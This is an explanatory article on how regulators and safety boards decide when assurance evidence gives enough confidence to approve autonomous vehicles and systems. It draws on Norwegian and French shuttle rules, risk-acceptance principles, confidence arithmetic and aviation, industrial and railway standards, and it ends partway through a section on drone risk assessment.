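# How safety assurance confidence is judged sufficient to approve an autonomous system, and when sector standards set the threshold

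## What does it mean to be confident enough to let an autonomous system operate?

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe. An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, drone, robot or software agent, makes decisions without direct human control. Before it starts operating, an approver uses the assurance evidence to decide whether to allow it. The approver may be a regulator, a company's safety board or a military officer who answers for the risk. The threshold is the point at which the evidence is sufficient for approval. In some industries, a published standard or regulation sets part of the threshold in advance. In others, the approver has to work it out for each system.

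In April 2026, Norway's road authority, Statens vegvesen, decided whether an autonomous bus in Stavanger could run without a safety driver. The bus, a battery-electric Karsan e-ATAK, is a little over eight metres long and has room for 52 passengers. It had carried passengers with a safety driver on board since June 2022, according to Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*. IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026) describes it driving in mixed traffic at up to 40 km/h, partly through a tunnel of about 800 metres. Statens vegvesen approved driverless operation on selected sections of the route, but the bus first had to pass a conditional pilot, according to IceNews' *Autonomous public buses approved in Norway* (2026). Someone still rides along to help passengers, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* explains,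 and operators in a control centre must give permission before the bus changes lane or overtakes.

Statens vegvesen's *Veiledning til søker*, its guidance for anyone who wants to try out a self-driving vehicle, covers both how safe the bus had to be and how sure the authority had to be of that safety. During the trial, road safety must be at least as well protected as it would have been without the vehicle. The applicant's description of the automated system must also give reassurance (*trygghet*) that the system is sufficiently safe. The safety comparison is rough, but an engineer can work towards it, whereas there is no published threshold for how much reassurance is enough.

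Confidence is how strongly the evidence justifies believing a claim, whatever level of safety the claim describes. Suppose, with invented figures, that buses with human drivers injure someone on such streets once in two million kilometres. One applicant claims a rate of one injury in ten million kilometres and offers a few weeks of trial runs as evidence. Another claims one in three million and offers ten years of records from similar streets. Both claims meet the Norwegian condition. The first describes a safer bus, but the approver has much less reason to believe it. Statisticians use "confidence level" more narrowly, for a calculated figure such as 95% attached to a bound on a failure rate. A tester could compute a very high confidence level from runs in dry weather, and the approver would still know little about the bus in heavy rain.

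### What the approver has to go on

The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property", and the justification has to come from evidence. Statens vegvesen asks an applicant with a vehicle like the Stavanger bus for sensor specifications, results of earlier tests or simulations, and, because the bus drives itself in normal traffic, a separate analysis of the risks in its automated functions. It also asks for an assessment of the road. A street that needs many special traffic rules to make up for the vehicle's limitations may be a poor place for the trial.

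Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, distinguishes evidence about how the developer built the system from evidence gathered by testing and using it in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021). Dstl also wants evidence against the system. Developers should try to make it misbehave, and if they find no problems, they have probably not looked hard enough. An application full of passed tests is therefore weaker than it looks if nobody tried to make the bus fail. Dstl also makes clear that assurance, even when based on good evidence, does not guarantee complete safety.

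The applicant presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition comes from a British defence standard, and *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for its method of building safety cases. Engineers specify the environment as the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and traffic in which they designed the system to operate. Hawkins and colleagues show why detail matters with the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area whose domain lists only "people". Children differ from adults in ways that affect safety, so the domain has to list them separately.

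A second city shows how much confidence in a system depends on its environment. On 25 May 2026 a bus of the same model began carrying passengers in central Gothenburg, Sweden, with a safety driver on board. About an hour later an oncoming tour bus passed close to the centre line, and the automated system braked from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds. A tram some 12 metres behind ran into the back of the bus at about 22 km/h. No one was seriously hurt. These figures come from an internal investigation by the operator, Vy, which also runs the Stavanger bus, as reported in The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg*. Vy concluded that the tram had probably been following too closely, but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. The Norwegian approval went ahead, but according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*, the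 authorities withdrew the Gothenburg bus's permit, and the project leader judged city-centre traffic too complex for the current technology.

One collision is weak evidence of how often such a bus will crash, and it did not require the two countries to agree. A safety case for this bus in Stavanger does not cover the same bus operating near trams in Gothenburg.

The collision also illustrates residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Engineers can make a bus brake more readily so that it hits less of what is in front of it, but then more vehicles will hit it from behind. Hawkins and colleagues list this hazard, a rear-end collision after a needless stop, for an autonomous car at a roundabout. Some risk remains whatever the engineers do, and somebody has to accept it. An acceptance criterion is the stated condition that this remaining risk must meet. In Norway,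 the criterion compares the risk with that of the same road without the self-driving vehicle.

### York's objective 4.3

The University of York's Body of Knowledge is an online reference for people who assure or regulate robots and autonomous systems. Its section *4.3 Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour* states the approver's problem most clearly. The objective is to demonstrate "sufficient confidence" that the system's behaviour will be "sufficiently safe" throughout its life. The approver must therefore judge both how safe the system needs to be and how confident they need to be that it is that safe.

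According to York, the level of confidence varies with the assurance activities the applicant carries out and with the nature and amount of the evidence. It has to be high enough for a defensible decision on whether to let the system operate. An approver can defend a decision to a court or an injured passenger by showing that the evidence justified it at the time, even if it later proves wrong. A decision that rests on a hunch, or on a supplier's reputation alone, is not defensible.

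York then states that the judgement of how much confidence is enough is subjective. Standards and other guidance may help in some domains, while in others people may have to judge case by case, using a risk-based approach. In July 2026, the "Practical guidance" section further down the page still read "To be determined", seven years after York published the full structure of the reference. The index in the University of York's *Body of Knowledge* also lists practical guidance for finding out which rules apply (4.1.1) and for understanding them (4.1.2), but none for 4.3.

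For the case-by-case route, entry 4.3 refers readers to the neighbouring entry, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *4.2 Risk acceptance*, which has two sentences of practical guidance. Some regulatory regimes have very clear criteria, such as ALARP (risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable"), while in other cases the approver may need a more ad hoc justification. This guidance doesn't help an approver decide how sure to be about the size of the residual risk, because 4.2 covers how much of that risk to accept and assumes its size is already known.

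How much confidence is enough depends on what is at stake. Dstl would ask for far more assurance for a transatlantic airliner than for a handful of machines in brief use. It warns that without sufficient assurance, people may use a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, and so miss valuable opportunities. Delay can also reduce safety, because Dstl expects some of the greatest benefits in safety-related work, such as medical robots or vehicles that go to dangerous places instead of people. Demanding as much confidence as anyone can produce could prolong that delay, and it would also cost more, since more assurance needs more evidence.

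Approving too early is a more visible mistake than waiting too long, though. The Gothenburg collision led to an investigation report and a withdrawn permit. If Stavanger had kept its safety driver two years longer than necessary, there would have been no report and probably no headline. An approver who must defend decisions in public therefore has a reason to lean towards delay, and York's word "defensible" does not correct for this.

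### "Sufficiently safe" as an input

York leaves "sufficient confidence" open. Its most detailed method, SACE, which Hawkins and colleagues revised in July 2026, takes a developer through eight stages, from defining the operating context to verifying the finished system. Each stage produces documents that fill in a ready-made pattern of argument. The top-level claim in that argument is that the system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its operational life.

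Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and they use it as an input to the third stage, where developers write the rules for how the system must behave. Finding and justifying that definition is beyond the scope of their document. They promise separate guidance on it and refer readers to York's Body of Knowledge in the meantime.

People may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent system under human control, so comparing the two directly may be a poor way to judge whether the autonomous one is safe enough. Autonomy also brings new risks, which somebody has to weigh against its safety benefits. The judgment involves ethical, legal and domain-specific factors too.

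The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in the UK, asked the public about three possible safety standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average human driver. None won a majority. Each also has the problem that human drivers vary enormously with age, health, experience and distraction. Hawkins and colleagues mention the alternative of judging the car in specific scenarios instead of on its overall average. A car could be safer than the average driver overall but more dangerous around cyclists, so judging it by scenario should help to spread the risk fairly.

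The Norwegian criterion raises similar doubts, because "at least as well protected" might mean fewer injuries in total or no increase for any one group of road users, and a bus could meet one reading but not the other. It is reasonable for an engineering method to leave the definition out, since engineers have no special authority over what risks a town should bear. But a developer can then follow every step of SACE correctly and produce a safety case whose top claim is only as sound as a definition from elsewhere.

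### Why autonomy makes the judgement harder

Approvers faced both questions long before there were autonomous systems, but they can now examine much less of a system's future behaviour in advance. Under York's definitions, an autonomous system, unlike a merely automatic one such as a kettle that switches itself off, is expected to work in an open environment and choose among a very large range of options under considerable uncertainty. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an urban street may produce too many scenarios for anyone to write out in full. The analysis will therefore miss some hazardous scenarios, and no one will have designed safeguards against them. The approver needs some confidence that this unexamined remainder is small, which is hard to get from tests of the scenarios that people did think of.

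Learned components weaken the evidence in another way. In a conventional system, engineers break a clear requirement into precise smaller ones, test those, and use the links between them to argue that the whole system behaves as required. Dstl describes this chain as much less precise for systems that contain AI. Developers train a learned component on examples, so the training data partly replace a written requirement, and if the data do not show the intended behaviour, neither will the component. Badly chosen test data can give too much or too little confidence in the result. Developers have to test again after a change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware.

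Traditional systems often rely on a human operator to cope with whatever the designers failed to foresee. Without an operator, the system has to cope by itself, so the approver also needs evidence about how it will handle situations that nobody has described. According to Dstl, people value these systems for their ability to respond to the unexpected, but that ability also makes their behaviour hard to predict.

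In Stavanger, the person overseeing the bus now works from a control room, and Statens vegvesen had to assess the bus, the operators and the mobile network between them together. Having a person on board does not guarantee safety either. In Gothenburg, the safety driver was pressing the brake lightly shortly before the system stopped the bus on its own.

York's entry describes two ways to set a threshold. A sector standard can specify in advance what evidence or performance is enough. Otherwise, the approver decides for one system and one use, according to the risk. The Norwegian guidance draws on both. It suggests methods such as ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, for the risk analysis, and refers applicants to the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving for definitions and requirements. Officials still decide, route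 by route, whether the result is reassuring enough. How much of that decision a standard can settle, and how well officials judge where no standard applies, vary a great deal between industries.

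## How does the risk at stake decide how much confidence is needed?

Where no standard applies, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York recommends a risk-based approach that starts from objective 4.2, risk acceptance. A sub-entry, *Evaluating risks and benefits of RAS operation* (RAS stands for robotics and autonomous systems), covers weighing risk against benefit. Approvers will face this trade-off more often with autonomous systems than they did with conventional machines. On confidence, the sub-entry states that a justifiable decision must consider the uncertainty in the assessment of risk and benefit, but it lists how to do so as "To be determined".

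Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international guide for writers of safety standards. Doubt about a safety claim changes the probability, so an approver who knows how much risk is tolerable can, in principle, work out how much doubt is tolerable.

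### What counts as a tolerable risk

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. It offers several rationales for accepting residual risk. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), all of them need a benchmark but take it from different sources, so the same driverless shuttle on a town route could pass under one rationale and fail under another.

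In Britain the usual principle is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The shuttle's operator would consider each available measure, such as a lower speed outside the school or a steward on board, and either adopt it or show that its cost is grossly disproportionate. The test does not compare the shuttle with human drivers, so a shuttle twice as safe as the bus it replaces still fails if a cheap improvement has not been made. There is normally also an upper limit on the risk. Under an archived version of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Risk Acceptance* (2007), project staff had to ask whether risks were "Broadly Acceptable or Tolerable" as well as ALARP, so a risk above the tolerable range failed however much it would cost to reduce.

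France's transport code requires every automated road transport system, including shuttles, to be at least as safe overall for users, staff and third parties as the existing level, or the level that comparable services achieve. This principle is called GAME, *globalement au moins équivalent* (overall at least equivalent), and is closely related to the older GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (overall at least as good). The *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), from STRMTG, the state body that oversees such systems, explains how to demonstrate this. For each hazard, applicants follow the regulation or recognised technical standard that covers it, if there is one. Otherwise they may compare their system with a reference system, which must be a driverless road system that does a comparable job in comparable conditions and has at least two years of service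 with a good record. If no such reference exists, they analyse the risk in detail.

The developer of a new kind of shuttle will often have to do the detailed analysis. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to derive a numerical target for this analysis from the accident record of conventional vehicles. The analyst sets one maximum rate, per kilometre or per hour, for fatal collisions and another for collisions that only injure, and may add a finer target for junctions if the data allow. The analyst then divides the target among the shuttle's functions, and within each function between breakdowns and situations the design cannot handle. Where the accident data are too thin or do not match the shuttle's conditions, the argument has to be qualitative.

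Because the French requirement applies to overall safety, an applicant can offset a weakness in one device with a gain in another, or with a stricter operating rule, if it justifies doing so. STRMTG does not allow credit for people who leave their cars to ride the shuttle, although that may be one of the town's main reasons for wanting it. Every route also needs its own analysis, since risks differ from street to street. Reducing one hazard can make another worse. STRMTG gives the example of a limit on deceleration, adopted to keep people from falling inside the vehicle, which could conflict with the braking needed to avoid a collision. The bus in Gothenburg that stopped in under three seconds shows that this conflict is a practical one.

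Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) limits the risk to each individual. Railway engineers take the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between about 5 and 15, which they put at roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system must not noticeably raise that rate, and the customary limit is 1 in 100,000 per person per year. For someone who rides the shuttle for an hour on each of 220 working days, this works out at one death in about 22 million passenger-hours. The EU's 2022 regulation has a similar-looking figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, but that figure covers everyone whom one vehicle might kill, while MEM covers the danger to one individual from the whole system. The MEM limit applies equally to a passenger and to a shopkeeper whose door the shuttles pass sixty times a day.

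Positive risk balance requires the shuttle to be safer than human drivers, which is stricter than GAME, where matching them is enough. But it counts only the net effect, so the shuttle may cause crashes that no human would, as long as it prevents more. In that respect it is the most permissive of the four. The principle entered the debate on automated driving through the report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister had appointed. According to a summary by iMOVE CRC, an Australian transport research centre, the Commission found automated driving to be an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers.

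Applying any of these comparisons requires an estimate of the shuttle's own risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the usual method, which multiplies how often each traffic scenario occurs in the operational design domain by the probability of a crash and the severity of the injuries, then adds up the results. This sum covers only listed scenarios, so *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) adds a separate condition that the developer have sufficient confidence that unlisted ones will not push the total past the acceptance criterion. None of the four principles for tolerable risk defines how much confidence is sufficient.

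### Doubt as a part of the risk

In *Confidence* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, three software-reliability researchers at City University in London, worked out how doubt affects a risk figure. They consider a system that has to respond correctly on certain occasions, which engineers call demands. For the shuttle, a demand might be a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Nobody knows exactly how likely the system is to fail on a demand. After looking at the evidence, an expert is prepared to say only that the failure probability is at most y, with doubt x. If x = 0.01, the expert is 99% sure that the probability is at most y.

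What should a risk assessor write down as the chance that the shuttle fails on the next demand? It is the average of all the possible failure probabilities, weighted by how strongly the expert believes in each. The expert's one statement does not fix those weights, so Bloomfield and colleagues choose the most pessimistic weights that agree with it:

- With probability 1 − x the claim is true. The worst value it allows is y itself, so all of this weight goes on y.
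- With probability x the claim is false. The worst value is then 1, a system that fails every time, so all of this weight goes on 1.

The average is (1 − x) × y + x × 1, which simplifies to x + y − xy.

Suppose the developer claims one failure in a million demands, and the expert is 99% sure the claim is true. The formula gives 0.01 + 0.000001 − 0.00000001, or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the claimed failure rate. Almost all of that 1% comes from the expert's doubt, so if the developer improved the shuttle to one failure in a billion and the doubt stayed the same, the result would still be about 1%.

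Engineers often try to allow for doubt by leaving a margin. For example, they collect evidence for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, then claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain. Bloomfield and colleagues had seen this reasoning in real safety cases. Under the formula, the expert must be 99.91% confident in the 1 in 10,000 figure to justify the 1 in 1,000 claim. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the required confidence rises above 99.999%, and they thought a real expert was unlikely to express that much confidence or to be believed.

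Doubt raises the average failure rate even without the pessimistic weights, though by less. A failure probability that is already close to zero cannot be much lower than the expert thinks, but it can be much higher. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an expert whose best guess was 3 failures in 1,000 demands. When that expert was only about 67% sure that the rate was below 1 in 100, the average was 1 in 100, more than three times the best guess. They also asked twelve experts to judge a safety function from a published nuclear case study. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100, but the average of their beliefs was still 1 in 100. The experiment was small and mainly showed that experts' doubt is lopsided in the way the model assumes.

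Two of the three researchers had earlier taken part in a study of computers in the British nuclear industry, which recommended a companion to ALARP called ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable". In their analysis, a test that removes some doubt about the shuttle lowers its assessed risk, as a better brake would, even though the shuttle itself hasn't changed. By that reasoning, an operator with a duty to reduce risk also has a duty to reduce doubt, until more evidence would cost too much. Nobody had adopted the recommendation by 2007.

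### When a false claim is not a catastrophe

A false safety claim rarely means that failure is certain. Trials would quickly expose a shuttle that hit every pedestrian who stepped out in front of it. If a claimed failure probability of one in a million is wrong, the true figure is more likely to be one in 100,000, or perhaps one in 10,000.

A limit on the worst case reduces the effect of doubt. If the approver is sure that the failure probability is at most w, the formula becomes (1 − x) × y + x × w. With the same claim of one in a million, the same 1% doubt, and a worst case of 1 in 1,000, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000. This is nearly a thousand times lower than before, but still eleven times the claim. The table shows expected failures per million demands when the developer claims one.

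| Doubt about the claim | At worst, certain failure | At worst, 1 in 1,000 | At worst, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,001 | 101 | 11 |
| 1% | 10,001 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 2 | 1.1 |

Across a row, the approver can tolerate ten times as much doubt if the worst case is ten times milder. The same applies to severity. If a failure at walking pace bruises someone and the same failure at 40 km/h kills, the approver can accept evidence for the slow shuttle that would be far too weak for the fast one. This arithmetic underlies the common view that an airliner needs more assurance than a few machines used briefly.

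Bloomfield and colleagues mention the cap, giving the example of being sure that one is not wrong by more than a factor of 100, and call such models harder to defend. The difficulty is that the cap is another claim that could be wrong. Suppose the approver is 99% sure that the 1-in-1,000 cap holds if the main claim is false, but cannot rule out any higher failure rate. That leaves a 1-in-10,000 chance that the shuttle always fails, which is nine times as much risk as everything else combined.

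A record of operation can support the cap. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) conceded that their original bound was too conservative for practical use when it rests on prior belief alone, and worked out how successful operation changes it. A single success rules out a system that always fails, and each further success makes the next-worst possibilities less believable. For an expert who was 99% sure of at most 5 failures in 10,000 demands, the worst-case figure before any operation was 105 in 10,000. It fell to 8.5 after ten demands without failure and to 5.7 after fifty.

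For the shuttle's claim of one failure in a million, with 1% doubt, the formula gives about 4.7 in a million after 1,000 successful demands and 1.4 in a million after 10,000. These results depend mostly on the expert's initial 99% confidence, because 10,000 successes alone could not establish a rate of one failure in a million. If the 99% is a guess, the results are no more reliable than that guess. The demands must also represent real operation, and somebody has to notice every failure.

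Bishop and colleagues describe how approvers handled this at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In the early 1990s, its software-based protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. The station also had a simpler, hardware-based protection system. A review of the whole plant found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands was enough for the software, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the hardware. The regulators accepted this less strict limit, and later testing supported it with high statistical confidence.

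The regulators could not make the software more trustworthy at that stage, so they reduced how much depended on it. A shuttle designer could do something similar with an emergency brake that shares no software with the driving system. Even so, Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident the regulators had needed to be before signing off, or what happened to the remaining doubt in the calculation.

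### What waiting costs

Collecting evidence takes time, and people die on the roads in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good*, published in 2017 by the American policy research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many. They compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

The model in Kalra and Groves (2017), *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, calculates the deaths each year with and without automated cars. The user supplies the inputs: how much people drive, how safe ordinary cars become, when and how fast automated cars spread, how safe those cars are at the start and later on, and whether owners can upgrade older ones. Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 possible futures.

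RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares early and delayed introduction of autonomous cars across 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and become 90% safer by 2035. They take 40 years to reach 80% of the miles driven, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then reach 80% of miles in only 30 years, but save just 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saves more lives in the short term in most of the 500 futures, and at least as many in the long term in all of them.

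This result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve by driving. If developers could make a car nearly perfect in simulation and small trials, there would be much less reason to sell it early. Kalra and Groves examined such conditions and found that deaths under the two policies could be about equal, but they judged the conditions implausible. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle developer, and stated that neither he nor his companies had influenced the work.

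The model leaves out the possibility that a bad crash turns the public against the technology. Kalra herself warned that a backlash, even against a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, so she thought the right policy probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Passages from the report in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) take the same middle position. Evidence suggests that the public wants more safety than the model requires. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), which reviews the research, an experimental study by Liu and others found that people want automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers, and that equal safety is far from enough for them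 to accept the cars. Most people also rate themselves as better than average at driving, so a promise to beat the average driver does not impress them much.

Who bears the risk also matters. The 1.1 million lives saved by 2070 are mostly those of people in later decades, while the people whom an early model kills are on the road now, and some of them are pedestrians who never chose to take part. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, by Menon and Alexander, treats informed consent and the acceptance of risk as of primary importance. Nolte and colleagues discuss Koopman and Widen, two American critics of current automotive safety standards, who object more generally to judging automated vehicles by net harm. Nolte and colleagues think existing definitions of risk can already accommodate this objection if "harm" covers damage to the things people value, such as lawful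 behaviour and mobility, as well as injuries. A 2018 survey by Hulse and others found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did. This is somewhat reassuring, but a favourable opinion falls well short of agreeing to bear the risk of an early model.

The French and RAND positions differ on whether to accept extra risk now to save more lives later. GAME protects the people on one route from becoming less safe than they are today, and offers no way to weigh extra risk to them against lives that better software might save elsewhere in 2050. An approver who applies it will therefore give little weight to Kalra and Groves's estimate of the lives lost by waiting, while a national ministry concerned with total road deaths will give that estimate great weight.

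Kalra and Groves also treat the car's safety at launch as known, though they acknowledge that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car is safer than a human driver. Doubt about the car's safety changes the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that an approver is 80% sure that a car is 10% safer than human drivers, and thinks that otherwise it is 50% more dangerous. For every 100 deaths that human drivers would cause, the approver should expect the car to cause 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 150 = 102. The car now looks slightly worse than the drivers it replaces, although it is still probably safer. If the approver were instead 80% sure that the car is 75% safer, with the same doubt, the expected number would be 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 150 = 50.

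An approver who wants to allow cars that are only slightly better than human drivers needs to be very sure of the measurement. In this example, the approver would need to be more than 83% sure to break even at launch. With a 75% margin, 40% would be enough.

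## In which sectors does a standard supply the threshold, and how?

Many sector standards set a target failure rate, such as one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Many also prescribe rigour, meaning the methods engineers must use and who must check the work. Some give a statistical confidence level for test results or field records, and some set a pass-or-fail test. A target rate alone does not answer York's question of how sure the approver must be that the system meets it, so most sectors combine these forms.

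### Industrial safety functions

IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. In a typical one, a sensor registers too much pressure in a tank, a controller sends a signal and a valve closes. Engineers give each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university course text from Norway, sets out the failure rates for each level:

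| Level | Needed less than once a year: probability of failure per demand | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the risk. Suppose the pressure in the tank gets too high once every two years, and the owner will tolerate a rupture once in 400 years. The valve may then fail on one demand in 200, which requires SIL 2. If the owner will tolerate a rupture only once in 4,000 years, the valve may fail on one demand in 2,000, which requires SIL 3. An authority, a company or society at large sets the tolerable frequency, and IEC 61508 converts it into a requirement for the valve. Nobody may claim a lower failure rate than the lower limit of the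 SIL 4 band. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions have it.

The level also determines how carefully engineers must work, because a failure rate doesn't capture every kind of fault. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of similar valves, but a mistake in the specification is there from the start and can't be predicted from records of wear. IEC 61508 addresses these "systematic" faults by prescribing methods. Engineers must document each development step at every level, and the required effectiveness of that documentation rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. They must also use at least one technique from a list that includes simulation, inspections and formal methods, which describe the design mathematically. An outside company usually assesses the result and issues a certificate.

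The standard also sets a minimum number of faults that each part of the function must survive, because an analyst who starts from optimistic figures can calculate an acceptable failure rate for a single sensor. Manufacturers with a long operating record may use simpler rules, which in one of Lundteigen's examples remove the need for a second pressure sensor. The analyst must then take failure rates from similar devices in similar surroundings and allow for their uncertainty, for instance by showing with 90% confidence that the function meets its target.

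There is no agreed amount of operating experience for this route. Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications. With 1,000 devices in use, accumulating that many hours takes about 3.4 years, and a software upgrade during that time can make the data worthless.

For software with a history of use, an annex to IEC 61508 shows how to turn failure-free operation into a reliability claim at a chosen confidence level. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates how much operation this requires. A continuously running SIL 3 function must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. To claim this with 95% confidence, a company needs 30 million hours without a failure, the same figure exida gives. For 99%, it needs 46 million. A SIL 3 function that works on demand needs only 3,000 failure-free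 demands for 95%, or 4,600 for 99%. Ladkin and Littlewood do not recommend either confidence level for general use, and the calculation does not link the choice of level to what is at stake.

As with the shuttle's operating record, these calculations hold only if someone noticed every failure. The software must also meet exactly the same mix of inputs in its new job as in its old one. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never occurs in the operating history, but it occurs now and then in the new application, and each time the safety function stops working. The reliability claim is wrong even though the inputs are almost identical to the old ones. Ladkin and Littlewood also imagine a supplier with 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than three times the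 SIL 3 requirement. They could not see how anyone would show that future runs will match past ones, since no two runs are likely to have had the same sequence of inputs.

### Airliners and trains

Large aeroplanes have the best-known target rate. The certification rule, numbered 25.1309 in both the American and the European codes, requires that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", which the regulators' guidance puts at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. No single failure may cause such an event, however unlikely.

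Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, trace the figure to the aim that such a failure should never happen in the life of an aircraft type. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes, so the rate has to be around one in a billion hours. The European guidance derives the same figure from accident records. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk from aircraft systems among them. The figure of a hundred was a convenient assumption, and the target has remained in use through many changes in what aircraft contain.

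Nobody can test software to this standard. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that it would take about 115,000 years with one copy, or more than a century with a thousand copies running continuously. Regulators therefore accept a prescribed amount of rigour instead of a measured failure rate. The usual standard, DO-178C, sets the number of objectives by the worst effect a software failure could have. Typical objectives are that every requirement can be traced to code and that the tests exercise every statement. Some objectives count as independent, meaning that someone other than the developer must verify them.

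| Worst effect of failure | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | none to demonstrate | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | none | E | 0 | 0 |

The target rates in the table apply to failures of aircraft systems. Meeting all 71 objectives does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and DO-178C does not require developers to show this.

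European railways use similar figures. EU rules on railway risk assessment offer much the same three routes as the French shuttle guidance: a recognised code of practice, a reference system or an explicit estimate of the risk. For the explicit estimate, a 2015 amendment set harmonised design targets for technical systems. A failure that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths may occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ if the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one. Once the supplier demonstrates the applicable rate, nobody has to reduce that risk further.

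This last provision makes the railway target more of a threshold than the ALARP principle, which always requires cheap improvements. The targets also help suppliers who sell in several countries, since an approver in one member state has less reason to re-examine what another has accepted. But the calculation covers only random failures. For systematic faults, the supplier must follow safety and quality processes that match the target, so a railway approver also relies on the rigour of those processes when judging software.

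### A drone over a suburb

The drone sector's scheme, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), comes closest to York's objective of "sufficient confidence". It covers drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need full aircraft certification. JARUS, a group of experts from national and regional aviation authorities, developed SORA. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) describes its purpose as establishing "a sufficient level of confidence" that an operation can be conducted safely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted this version, 2.5, in 2025.

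SORA starts from fixed acceptance criteria. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a limit of fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours. The limit for mid-air collisions is one per ten million flight hours where pilots mostly keep clear of each other by eye, and one per billion where air traffic control separates the traffic. EASA chose these values so that drones would pose no greater risk to third parties than crewed aircraft.

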